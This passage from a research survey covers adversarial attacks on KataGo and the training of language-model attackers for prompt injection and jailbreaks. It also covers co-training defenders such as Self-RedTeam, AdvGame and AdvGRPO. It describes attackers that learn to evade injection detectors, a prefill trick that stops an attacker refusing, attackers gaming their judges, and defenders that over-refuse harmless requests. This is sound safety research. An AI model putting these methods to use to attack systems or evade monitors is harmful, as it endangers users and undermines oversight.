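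Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against that version, and the attacker began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with two later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Every attacker in the table after the first was trained from an earlier one, and the training column shows only the additional training.

| KataGo version | Attack positions in its training | Attacker's added training (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
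|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Cyclic attacks | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | More cyclic attacks | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Also attacks on the December version | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

In February 2024, Wu added positions to KataGo's training data from the attacker that had beaten the December version. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. A new attacker, which made KataGo form a larger, more oblong ring, won 75% of games against the May version at the same number of visits. Against the December version at 65,536 visits, the new attacker won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that version.

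Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of weakness in the December version. In their "gift" attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, although it gains nothing from this. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, which saves one of the attacker's doomed groups. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May version.

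In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR.AI, a KataGo developer suggests why the cyclic patches generalise poorly. Rings can differ in size, in the shape of the groups inside and outside them, and in how close each group is to capture, so very many situations are possible. Self-play rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough. An attacker probably finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then specialises in them, leaving many others undiscovered. The gift attack has a narrower cause, which is that the rule against repetition almost never affects the best move and the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes.

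Wu's patches reliably stopped the attackers whose games he used, but not new variants of the same attack. They did make KataGo harder to beat, since no later attacker matched the original's 97% win rate against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits. It is less clear that they made attacks harder to find. The May 2024 attacker needed about a quarter as much added training as the December one and won more often. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because its training schedule was long and it happened to settle on a ring that was hard to improve. Both attackers also started with a working cyclic attack, so their added training is little evidence of how hard it is to find one from scratch.

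### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Attack positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's training games, so a larger share might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues tried this in nine rounds, using a form of adversarial training also applied to language models. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it.

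With at least 16 visits per move, the defender usually learned to beat the latest attacker and kept beating the earlier ones, but it did not become robust to the next one. After the ninth round, the final attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits per move and 42% when it used 65,536. The attacker's training, including all earlier rounds, totaled 26% of the defender's.

Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attacker took 5,114, so learning to resist a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but collecting them this way would take a lot of compute.

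Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the ring's size, its location and the group inside it varied. A human who knew how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly know how to beat them all, yet the defender kept losing to new variations.

To check whether the final defender had become more robust in general, the researchers trained two more attackers that had never played its intermediate versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Repeated training therefore gave partial protection. It also weakened ordinary play somewhat, as the unpatched June 2022 KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

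The series also shows that a weak attacker can make a defender look safe. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did badly once the defender used 16 or more visits. But the final attacker beat all three defenders, even when they used much more search. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers probably got stuck on poor strategies.

### A different network architecture

The Go programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program trained only on games against itself, for 563 GPU-days. With about 65,000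 visits per move, it won two of three games against professional players.

The original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, although the attacker's training used more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. Further self-play made the transformer both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker.

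The researchers think that leaves self-play as a likely cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that neither side tends to create. They suggest that PSRO might discover cyclic attacks and train the agent to resist them, as might DeepNash, a method for approximating equilibria that has worked in the board game Stratego. They also consider population-based methods, such as AlphaStar's, promising. They did not test any of these methods on Go, and the *Street Fighter* results give some reason for caution about PSRO and leagues.

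### Go robustness since 2024

ResTNet, a 2024 program whose network combines convolutions with a transformer, handled a fixed set of cyclic positions better than a similarly sized convolutional network, but it was still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still treats the KataGo attack as a leading example of an adversarial policy. It also describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute. Instead of training an attacker, MADRID searches for situations in which an agent plays badly.

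Researchers do not appear to have published a stronger attack on Go programs in 2025 or 2026, or a defence that withstands newly trained attackers. KataGo moved to larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, so their results do not show how vulnerable the newer versions are.

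## How is a language model trained to attack another model?

Researchers train most attackers of language models against a frozen copy of the defender, as the Go attackers learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker usually has only black-box access, meaning it can send text to the defender and read the output but cannot see the defender's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words. This is more limited than the Go attackers' grey-box access.

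### The training loop

The attacker starts as an ordinary language model, often a small one. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a goal from a list, such as getting an agent to send a password to an outside address.
2. Have the attacker write several attacks for that goal.
3. Run the defender on each attack.
4. Have the judge score each result, usually with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
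5. Adjust the attacker's weights so that attacks like the successful ones become more likely. The defender's weights stay the same.

Perez and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2022. Their reward came from a classifier that detected toxic language, so every attack had the same broad aim, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave each goal its own reward. Each goal consists of an instruction for the attacker and a set of criteria that the judge uses to score the result. One attacker can then practise causing many different failures.

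Later methods keep this design, which takes many queries. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 310 goals and went through the list 40 times, for a total of about 99,000 attacks.

### Learning from a group of attempts

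Most recent attackers learn with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024 as a way to train models in mathematics. Some older algorithms need a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same goal. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

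Suppose the attacker makes four attempts and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure.

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
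| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice, the algorithm adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The attacker learns nothing from this group, even if one attack nearly succeeded.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack succeeds with probability s, a group of K attacks is informative with probability

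1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attacks per group, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57% if one attack in ten succeeds on average, 8% if one in a hundred does, and 0.8% if one in a thousand does. Timbers and colleagues suspected that such rare success, known as sparse reward, was why their chess exploiter failed to learn against the stronger versions of its opponent.

### Getting the first successes

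Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against a Llama model with no special defences, but stayed near zero against models trained to resist prompt injection. They overcame this by training the attacker against an easy defender and a robust one at the same time. An attack earns full reward if it beats both and partial reward if it beats only one. At first almost all the reward comes from the easy defender, but some methods that work on it also work on the robust one. Training on the easy defender first and switching later did not help, because by then the attacker had become too specialised. They also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, since the attacker doesn't need to stay good at anything else.

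The resulting attackers were still fairly specialised. The one trained against GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of 100 test cases against that model, with one attempt per case. It succeeded in 56% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in its training, but in only 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers now use the method to test defences they build. *Heads of Security* (2026), for instance, trains RL-Hammer attackers against several models, each paired with an easier second target.

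*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why plain GRPO stalls when successes are rare. The attacker copies the wording of its few successes until its attacks are nearly identical, and it stops exploring before it finds anything better. The many failures also outweigh the rare success in each update. PISmith therefore adds a bonus for less predictable wording only when the attacker's output has become too uniform, and it multiplies the advantage of rare successes, for example by up to five. Both adjustments shrink as the success rate rises.

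They tested each adjustment against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Averaged over 13 sets of test cases, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded in 5% of tries. Adding only the multiplier raised this to 9%, only the bonus to 57%, and both to 87%. The multiplier did little by itself because there were few successes to multiply.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) introduces AutoInject, a system that learns from failed attacks as well. It stores the best attack so far, and a second language model estimates the probability that each new attack is better. Two failed attacks can then receive different rewards, so GRPO can compare them. On banking tasks against GPT-5 nano, this feedback raised the success rate from 25.0% to 36.6%. Against the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, it raised the rate only from 95.1% to 97.7%, since successes were already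 common.

Unlike the other methods, AutoInject also normally restarts training for each test case, with up to 260 queries. Its main results therefore measure how well an attacker does with many tries at a known target, not how well a trained attacker handles new cases.

### Choosing a sequence of defenders

These methods can fail completely against newer models. *Climbing the Hill* reports training attackers with PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Neither method succeeded in any of the 560 test cases, with ten tries at each.

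One approach uses PISmith to train a single attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models, much as the Go attackers were trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo. Before each stage, the attacker is frozen and tested to check that it already succeeds at least occasionally against the next defender.

An attacker trained against GPT-5 nano failed this check, with no successes in 1,800 attempts against Terra. When the researchers trained it against Terra anyway, it broke only 1.6% of cases within ten tries. Adding a stage of training against Luna before Terra raised the attacker's initial success rate against Terra to 1.9% of attempts. That was enough to learn from, and after training against Terra it broke 45.0% of cases within ten tries.

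When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-5 nano as the first defender in the sequence, the attacker's success rate against Luna within ten tries fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. The paper's examples, one attack from each stage, suggest why. The attacker trained against GPT-4o mini emphatically orders the agent to abandon the user's task, which developers train robust models to ignore. The attacker trained against GPT-5 nano keeps the user's task and presents the action it wants as a necessary first step, an approach that later attackers refine.

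The final attacker had trained only on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. Against Terra, it broke 58% of GitHub cases within ten tries, compared with 45% of everyday tasks and 32% of shopping tasks. Without further training, it also broke 47% of all cases against GPT-6 Luna and 22% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, but only 7% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the most robust model in its family, and the researchers could not afford to train against it.

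### Training a jailbreak attacker

An attacker may also get no reward because it refuses to write jailbreaks. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) solve this by starting the attacker's output with the number of the first item in a list, after which it tends to continue the list instead of refusing. They fine-tune the attacker on these continuations before reinforcement learning. A small Llama model trained without this step kept refusing and never learned to attack.

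SEMA's attacker writes all its messages for a conversation before the defender replies to any of them, and the judge scores only the last reply. This makes the search smaller and requires less compute, but the attacker cannot react to what the defender does. The messages usually start with general questions or a fictional setting, and the last one asks for the harmful content in a form that looks innocent by itself.

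SEMA, given one try per request, succeeded on an average of 80% of AdvBench's 520 requests across three defenders. Most of those requests were also in its training data, so its 75% success rate on HarmBench, a separate collection, is better evidence of how it handles new requests.

The table gives some of the main results for the newer methods. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn test prompt injections, and HarmBench tests jailbreaks.

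| Method | Defender | Test set | Tries per case | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 1 | 98% |
| RL-Hammer | GPT-5 | InjecAgent | 1 | 72% |
| RL-Hammer | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 1 | 51% |
| PISmith | GPT-5 nano | InjecAgent | 10 | 100% |
| PISmith | GPT-5 nano | AgentDojo | 10 | 38% |
| AutoInject | GPT-5 nano | AgentDojo | Up to 260 | 11% |
| AutoInject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | Up to 260 | 58% |
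| SEMA | GPT-4.1 mini | HarmBench | 1 | 80% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6 Luna | AgentDyn | 10 | 94% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6 Terra | AgentDyn | 10 | 45% |

The attack success rate depends on the test set as much as on the defender. In InjecAgent, the agent makes a single decision and has only two tools, one of them the tool the attacker wants it to use. AgentDojo's tasks take several steps and offer many tools, and AgentDyn's are even more open-ended. A low rate can also reflect narrow training of the attacker. PISmith's 38% came from an attacker trained only on workplace tasks, and adding AgentDyn's GitHub tasks to its training raised the rate to 75%.

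### Searching without training an attacker

Some automated red-teaming methods never change the attacker's weights. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes several versions of an attack and a judge model scores how close each one came to the goal. The search drops the low-scoring versions, generates variations of the rest, and repeats. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can take hundreds of runs for a single task. That is acceptable for a final test of a defender, but too many runs per task for producing thousands of attacks to train it on. A trained attacker can reuse what it learns from exploring one task on many others.

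Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for a varied collection of attacks. It keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. At each step, a language model rewrites an attack from the grid to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces the attack already there if a judge prefers it. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that, unlike reinforcement learning, this search needs human-written attacks to start from.

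Rainbow Teaming's grid is a population of attack texts, whereas a league is a population of agents. The texts can be reused or rewritten, but the grid stops changing once the search ends. An agent in a league can write attacks for new goals and keep learning as its opponents change. The difference is smaller when an agent settles on one formula. Wen and colleagues observed that RL-Hammer often puts the same sentences before and after any goal, in which case a user could reuse those sentences without the model. The methods described so far each train a single attacker at a time, so none of them is a league.

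Training may not always beat searching. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with an evolutionary search given the same number of queries. The two performed about equally against small open models. On banking tasks against GPT-5 nano, however, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases and the search in 13.9%.

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report a more favourable result for searching. AUTOPI prompts a language model to write an attack with each of 132 listed techniques, then revises the failed attacks using a judge's feedback. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* had a higher success rate at equal cost. But against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model they tested, AUTOPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of the other recent attackers. A good list of techniques may therefore partly replace training.

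### How attackers cheat the judge

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for whatever the judge counts as success, even when it reveals no weakness in the defender. Feng and colleagues showed this by rewarding an attacker whenever the defender did not refuse. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The defender never refused, and a stricter judge found no successful attacks.

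SEMA's normal reward is designed to prevent this. A judge model gives the defender's last reply three scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is

½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

Alignment measures how well the reply answers the original harmful request. A reply that scores 0.8 for both risk and detail earns a reward of 0.72 if its alignment is 0.9, but only 0.08 if its alignment is 0.1. When Feng and colleagues removed alignment from the reward, the success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, while the defenders refused less often.

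Attackers can also exploit rewards for following a required format. RL-Hammer has to put its attack between two markers, because without this rule it sometimes repeated itself endlessly. When Wen and colleagues gave a small separate reward for using the markers, the attacker perfected the format and neglected the attack. They now reward the attacker only if the attack succeeds and the format is correct.

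Bullwinkel and colleagues found another shortcut while developing AdvGRPO, a method that can train an attacker alone or together with a defender. In longer conversations, the attacker often answered the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. The researchers added a judge that reads the attacker's messages and checks that they pursue the goal, follow the assigned strategy and make sense. A simple program sets the judge's score to zero if a message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which are typical of an answer.

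Prompt injections are often easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action. AgentDojo, for example, checks whether the money moved or the email went to the right address. Persuasive text cannot fool such a check. But PISmith's 87% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B came from tests outside AgentDojo, in which GPT-4o mini decided whether each attack had worked and may have misjudged some of them.

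Attackers can learn to evade a model that checks their output. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect prompt injections, and it flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's attacks. They then added a reward for escaping detection. The retrained attacker succeeded in 97% of cases, and none of its attacks were flagged by GPT-4o mini or by three other detectors that had played no part in the reward. An attacker could learn to fool a judge model that supplies its reward in the same way, so a second judge that it has not trained against is a better check on its successes, though still not certain to catch every error.

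## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

Training an attacker against a frozen defender exposes weaknesses but doesn't repair them. In co-training, the defender learns in the same run, so each side adapts to the other. In each round of an early system, *MART* (Ge and colleagues, 2023), one language model wrote new attacks on a target model, and the researchers then fine-tuned the target to respond safely to them. After several rounds, the target's rate of unsafe responses had fallen by 84.7% according to a reward model, which scores responses automatically, but by only 53.7% according to human raters. Newer systems replace this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or related methods that learn from a judge's verdicts.

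### The two objectives

Bullwinkel and colleagues state the objectives in a simple form. A judge model gives each reply to a harmful request a harm score A between 0 and 1, and each reply to a harmless request a helpfulness score H between 0 and 1. The attacker maximises the average of A. The defender maximises

average of (1 − A) on harmful requests + average of H on harmless requests

Without the second term, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The table assumes that half the requests are harmful and half are harmless, and that every answer gets the maximum score for harm or helpfulness.

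| Defender's behaviour | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The helpfulness term works only while the defender still answers some harmless requests. With GRPO, the defender learns nothing from a request if all its replies to that request are refusals.

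### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model both attacks and defends. Its training requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some disguised. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to get a harmful answer, or makes a harmless one look dangerous so that the defender refuses it. As defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. In both roles, it reasons privately and passes on only the final text. Half the requests go to the defender without being rewritten, so it also practises on plain ones.

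A judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. With illustrative point values, the defender gains one point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It also gains a point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. Separate rewards encourage both roles to follow the required format and encourage the attacker to preserve the intent of the original request.

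With an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything does better under this scoring than one that answers everything. Refusing everything gets 2 points on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, for an average of 1. Answering everything gets −2 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, for an average of 0, compared with 2 for a perfect defender.

Using one model for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots. But the same weights have to learn two opposing roles. They normalise the rewards for each role separately, which they found critical. Even so, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused to write the attack in 25% of cases, apparently because the caution it learned as a defender carried over. Qwen models almost never refused.

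Reinforcement learning alone also made the models worse at ordinary conversation. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. The standard version of Self-RedTeam therefore adds fine-tuning on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. This raised the win rate to 34.9% but made the safety improvement smaller.

### AdvGame: two models with different goals

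In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues train separate attacker and defender models in a system called AdvGame. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender.

AdvGame also rejects the zero-sum reward. Its defender should deflect harmful requests by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. The judge's instructions put unreadable text in the same bottom band as a direct answer to the harmful request, since neither deflects. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

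AdvGame instead rewards the defender for deflecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and rewards the attacker for getting the defender to answer harmful requests or deflect harmless ones. Gibberish is bad for both sides, so the game is not zero-sum.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and a judge rejects any version that changes its meaning.
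2. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, and the defender learns from these choices.
4. The judge compares the two attacks by looking at the defender's better reply to each, and the attacker learns from that choice.

Both models learn by direct preference optimization, which needs to know only which of two texts is better. For a winning text w and a losing text l, the loss that training reduces is

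−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the current model assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, β is a constant (0.1 in AdvGame), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's rises above its value in the original model.

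To steady the training, AdvGame uses models whose weights are a moving average of recent versions to generate both the attacks and the replies. Paulus and colleagues tested this and other choices on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of AdvGame | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
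| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO with numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |

Training the defender against an attacker that also improved during training roughly halved the rate of successful attacks on WildJailbreak, but the type of judge and the use of weight averaging mattered more. When the judge scored replies one at a time, the reward curves looked better while the defender became less safe, which suggests the models had learned to exploit the judge.

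### AdvGRPO: alternating updates

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable in their game, although they note that better tuning might help. Bullwinkel and colleagues got GRPO to work with AdvGRPO, which also uses two models. They first train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. They then pair it with an untrained defender and alternate between the two, updating one for ten steps while the other stays frozen. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and *CHASE* (2026) also describe systems that alternate GRPO updates.

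AdvGRPO gives its attacker one reward for the harm in the defender's reply and another for the quality of the attacker's own prompt. It normalises each reward separately before combining them, because in a simple sum the reward that varied less within a group of attempts would have little influence.

Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and they reach the defender unaltered. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, by contrast, the attacker also disguises harmless requests. The defender also gets no reward for answering an English request mostly in a different script, because the judge could misgrade such an answer.

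The harm score also counts detail, so an on-topic, detailed reply with no harmful content can still score 0.5. On a harmful request, the defender therefore does better with a plain refusal than with a long, safe discussion of the subject. AdvGame's judge ranks the safe discussion above the refusal.

### How the defenders compare

All three teams trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table groups the results by who reported them, because the teams' tests differed. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak attacks are fixed prompts. The next two columns show how often the defender answered harmless requests that were disguised (WildJailbreak) or worded in a way that sounds dangerous (XSTest). MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

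| Reported by | Defender | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original model | 27.8% | 86.4% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 71.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam without extra fine-tuning | 7.6% | 31.8% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 71.8% |
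| Paulus and colleagues | Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 71.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 73.5% |
| | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
| | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 73.3% |

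Teams report widely varying results for the original model, so each defender is best compared with the original as measured by the same team. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame cut attack success by 88%, AdvGRPO by 63% or 75% depending on the attacker, and the standard Self-RedTeam by a little over 40%. None of the methods noticeably affected MMLU scores.

AdvGame and Bullwinkel and colleagues' method both left XSTest compliance almost unchanged from their own starting points. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer more XSTest requests than AdvGame's, but they copied AdvGame's figure from the earlier paper, where the original model also scored much lower.

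The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of game. Self-RedTeam with extra fine-tuning takes about three hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame had up to 48 hours on sixteen GPUs of the same type. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak, whereas AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from AdvBench. Both differences may contribute to AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak.

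Results against attacks that adapt to the defender are mixed. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, the search method TAP succeeded in 48.8% of cases against the original model, 40.3% against Self-RedTeam and 10.0% against AdvGame. GCG, which uses the model's weights to find attack strings that are often unreadable, succeeded in 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3% of cases respectively. AdvGame thus lost its advantage over Self-RedTeam on a kind of attack that its attacker never used in training. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker that spreads its request over several messages, and found that Self-RedTeam training reduced its success rate only from 88% to 80%.

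### Defenders that refuse too much

Including harmless requests in training does not reliably prevent over-refusal. AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model also went from answering 98.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests to answering 69.9%. With the GRPO version of AdvGame, attack success fell to 1.5%, and the model answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

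Paulus and colleagues think the attacker is to blame, because Llama was worse than Qwen at writing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which gave its defender less practice at telling them apart from real ones. Such prompts are also easy to leave out of an evaluation. XSTest checks whether individual words trigger refusals, but checking whether a prompt's structure does requires a test like WildJailbreak. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with Self-RedTeam but without private reasoning, it answered 98.5% of XSTest requests and only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak ones.

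Paulus and colleagues also tested a published Llama defender from LifelongSA, a method that alternates between training an attacker and a defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it only 0.1% of the time, the lowest rate in their comparison, but the defender answered just 11.2% of the harmless requests. A very low attack success rate can therefore come from a model that refuses nearly everything.

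### Keeping attacker and defender in balance

Co-training also fails if one side gets too far ahead. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. If every attack fails, neither model has much to learn from. The Go experiments showed a similar imbalance, in that far more compute went into finding new attacks than into learning to resist them.

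The researchers removed the attacker's head start and other choices one at a time to measure the effect of each. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The attacker had 14 billion parameters.

| Version of AdvGRPO | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |
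| Rewards added without separate normalisation | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 |
| Models take turns after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 |

Removing any component made the defender less safe on average but hardly changed its answers to harmless requests or its general knowledge. The head start and the separate normalisation seem to matter most on WildJailbreak, but the results without them varied so much that three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. Both components appear to make a bad run less likely.

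Wen, He and colleagues also fine-tuned their attacker before training it against the defender, because an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They used examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with the reasoning behind each one.

A stronger attacker also seems to produce a safer defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice the size, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so some of the gain may have come from the defender refusing more requests of every kind. The comparison also uses only one run with each attacker.

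Removing a model's tendency to refuse is not enough to make it a strong attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave several models modified this way the same instructions as their trained attackers and tested them against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Attacker | Success with one message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
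| Model with refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Model trained with AdvGRPO | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Removing refusals made the model slightly worse at attacking. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to be unsafe succeeded in only 11.5% of cases over several messages, or 35.5% when it followed a known strategy of gradual escalation. The models no longer refused to help with an attack, but they had not learned what persuades a defender.

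### What the theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's idealised game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. In this game, an unsafe reply is worth −1 to the defender and a safe one at least 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium, the attacker must already be doing at least as well.
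3. The defender could switch to refusing everything and get at least 0.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

When the defender's replies are partly random, the guarantee applies only to their average value, so individual replies can still be unsafe. Suppose the value of the game is 0 and the defender answers some prompt with an excellent reply, worth 1, 60% of the time and an unsafe one, worth -1, 40% of the time. The average is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to use that prompt, and the equilibrium can include this behavior. Wen, He and colleagues rule this out with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. Every reply the defender might give is then safe.

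Both proofs assume the defender always has a safe reply available, such as a refusal. They do not guarantee that the defender will be useful. They also define safety by the reward, so an unsafe reply counts as safe if the judge mistakenly scores it that way.

The larger difficulty is reaching an equilibrium at all. Liu and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee this, and Wen, He and colleagues consider an exact solution generally intractable for language models. In practice, each update moves a model slightly towards a best response to an opponent that will soon change. Even exact best responses can cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

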